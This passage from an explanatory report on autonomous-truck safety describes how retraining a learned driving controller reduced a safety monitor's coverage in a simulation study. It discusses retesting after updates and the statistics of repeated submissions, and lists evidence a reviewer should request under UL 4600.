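| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 and 0.29 | 76% and 57% | 0.120 and 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 and 0.32 | 73% and 54% | 0.130 and 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 and 0.51 | 75% and 60% | 0.173 and 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 and 0.55 | 74% and 60% | 0.192 and 0.220 |

C5 drove better than C2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor added, C5 crashed more often than C2. With twice the vehicles, it crashed 18% more often. C5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could also prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. A prediction based on the coverage measured with C2 would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5 with the monitor, averaged over the four levels of traffic, but the actual figure was 0.174.

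Learning to avoid easy crashes explains the fall in coverage, but cannot by itself make the car less safe. Total crashes with the monitor rose, so C5 must also have caused some hard crashes more often than C2 did. An update to the truck's perception could do similar harm, and retraining the camera check could also raise the joint rate.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and the researchers varied traffic, not weather. The set-up also did not let the monitor's false alarms cause crashes. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, without claiming that it is common. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on separate sensors for independence, because this monitor had its own sensor and its own kind of software.

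No direct replication appears to have been published. The nearest later work, *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), changed the vehicle instead of training the controller further. It used a "shield" that blocks a learned controller's unsafe actions. When the researchers altered the vehicle's mass and braking force but left the shield as it was, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes and a heavy vehicle. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, but it intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

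### Testing again after every update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the whole architecture whenever the learning component changes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls for release tests that run the updated software together with its monitor and fallback. For the truck, this means testing both functions together after a change to either one or to a shared part such as the exposure control, even if the change improves one function's average performance.

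Repeating the test on stored recordings may take only computing time, but developers who study each joint failure and retrain until it disappears will eventually fit the software to the recordings. Werling and colleagues keep validation data separate from development data and recommend restricting the developers' access to it. Even with new data, repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass by chance. If a version exactly at the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing, and a company submits 20 such versions, each tested on new drives, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many versions the company tested.

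### What a reviewer should ask for

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) describes it as claim-based, meaning that it prescribes topics a safety case must address, and says it covers the reliability of sensing the operating environment. According to UL, the safety case must credibly argue that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects. A UL press release states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. The scope of the 2023 edition calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A reviewer can use UL 4600 to demand an argument, but must agree on the joint failure rate with the manufacturer.

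The evidence for that rate should include:

- the definitions of a missed exit and a dangerous perception error, with proof that the makers fixed them before the test;
- all four counts for every group of conditions, with the upper limit on each joint rate;
- the source of the weather readings and object positions, and the error of each instrument;
- the number of separate drives, fog banks and objects behind the image count;
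- the rule that decided which recordings entered the test;
- a comparison with real weather for every result from a simulator or from added fog;
- the software versions of both functions, and the number of versions that failed before this one passed.

Some claims of independence rest on inadequate evidence even if their arithmetic is correct. A supplier may cite a second network, a different sensor or a separate development team without counting how often the ODD check and task perception fail together. Another may multiply two failure rates from different recordings, or report no joint failures without giving the number of drives. A year of fleet data with no missed ODD exits is equally weak evidence if the trucks stayed inside their ODD, or if the ODD check determined which data were saved.
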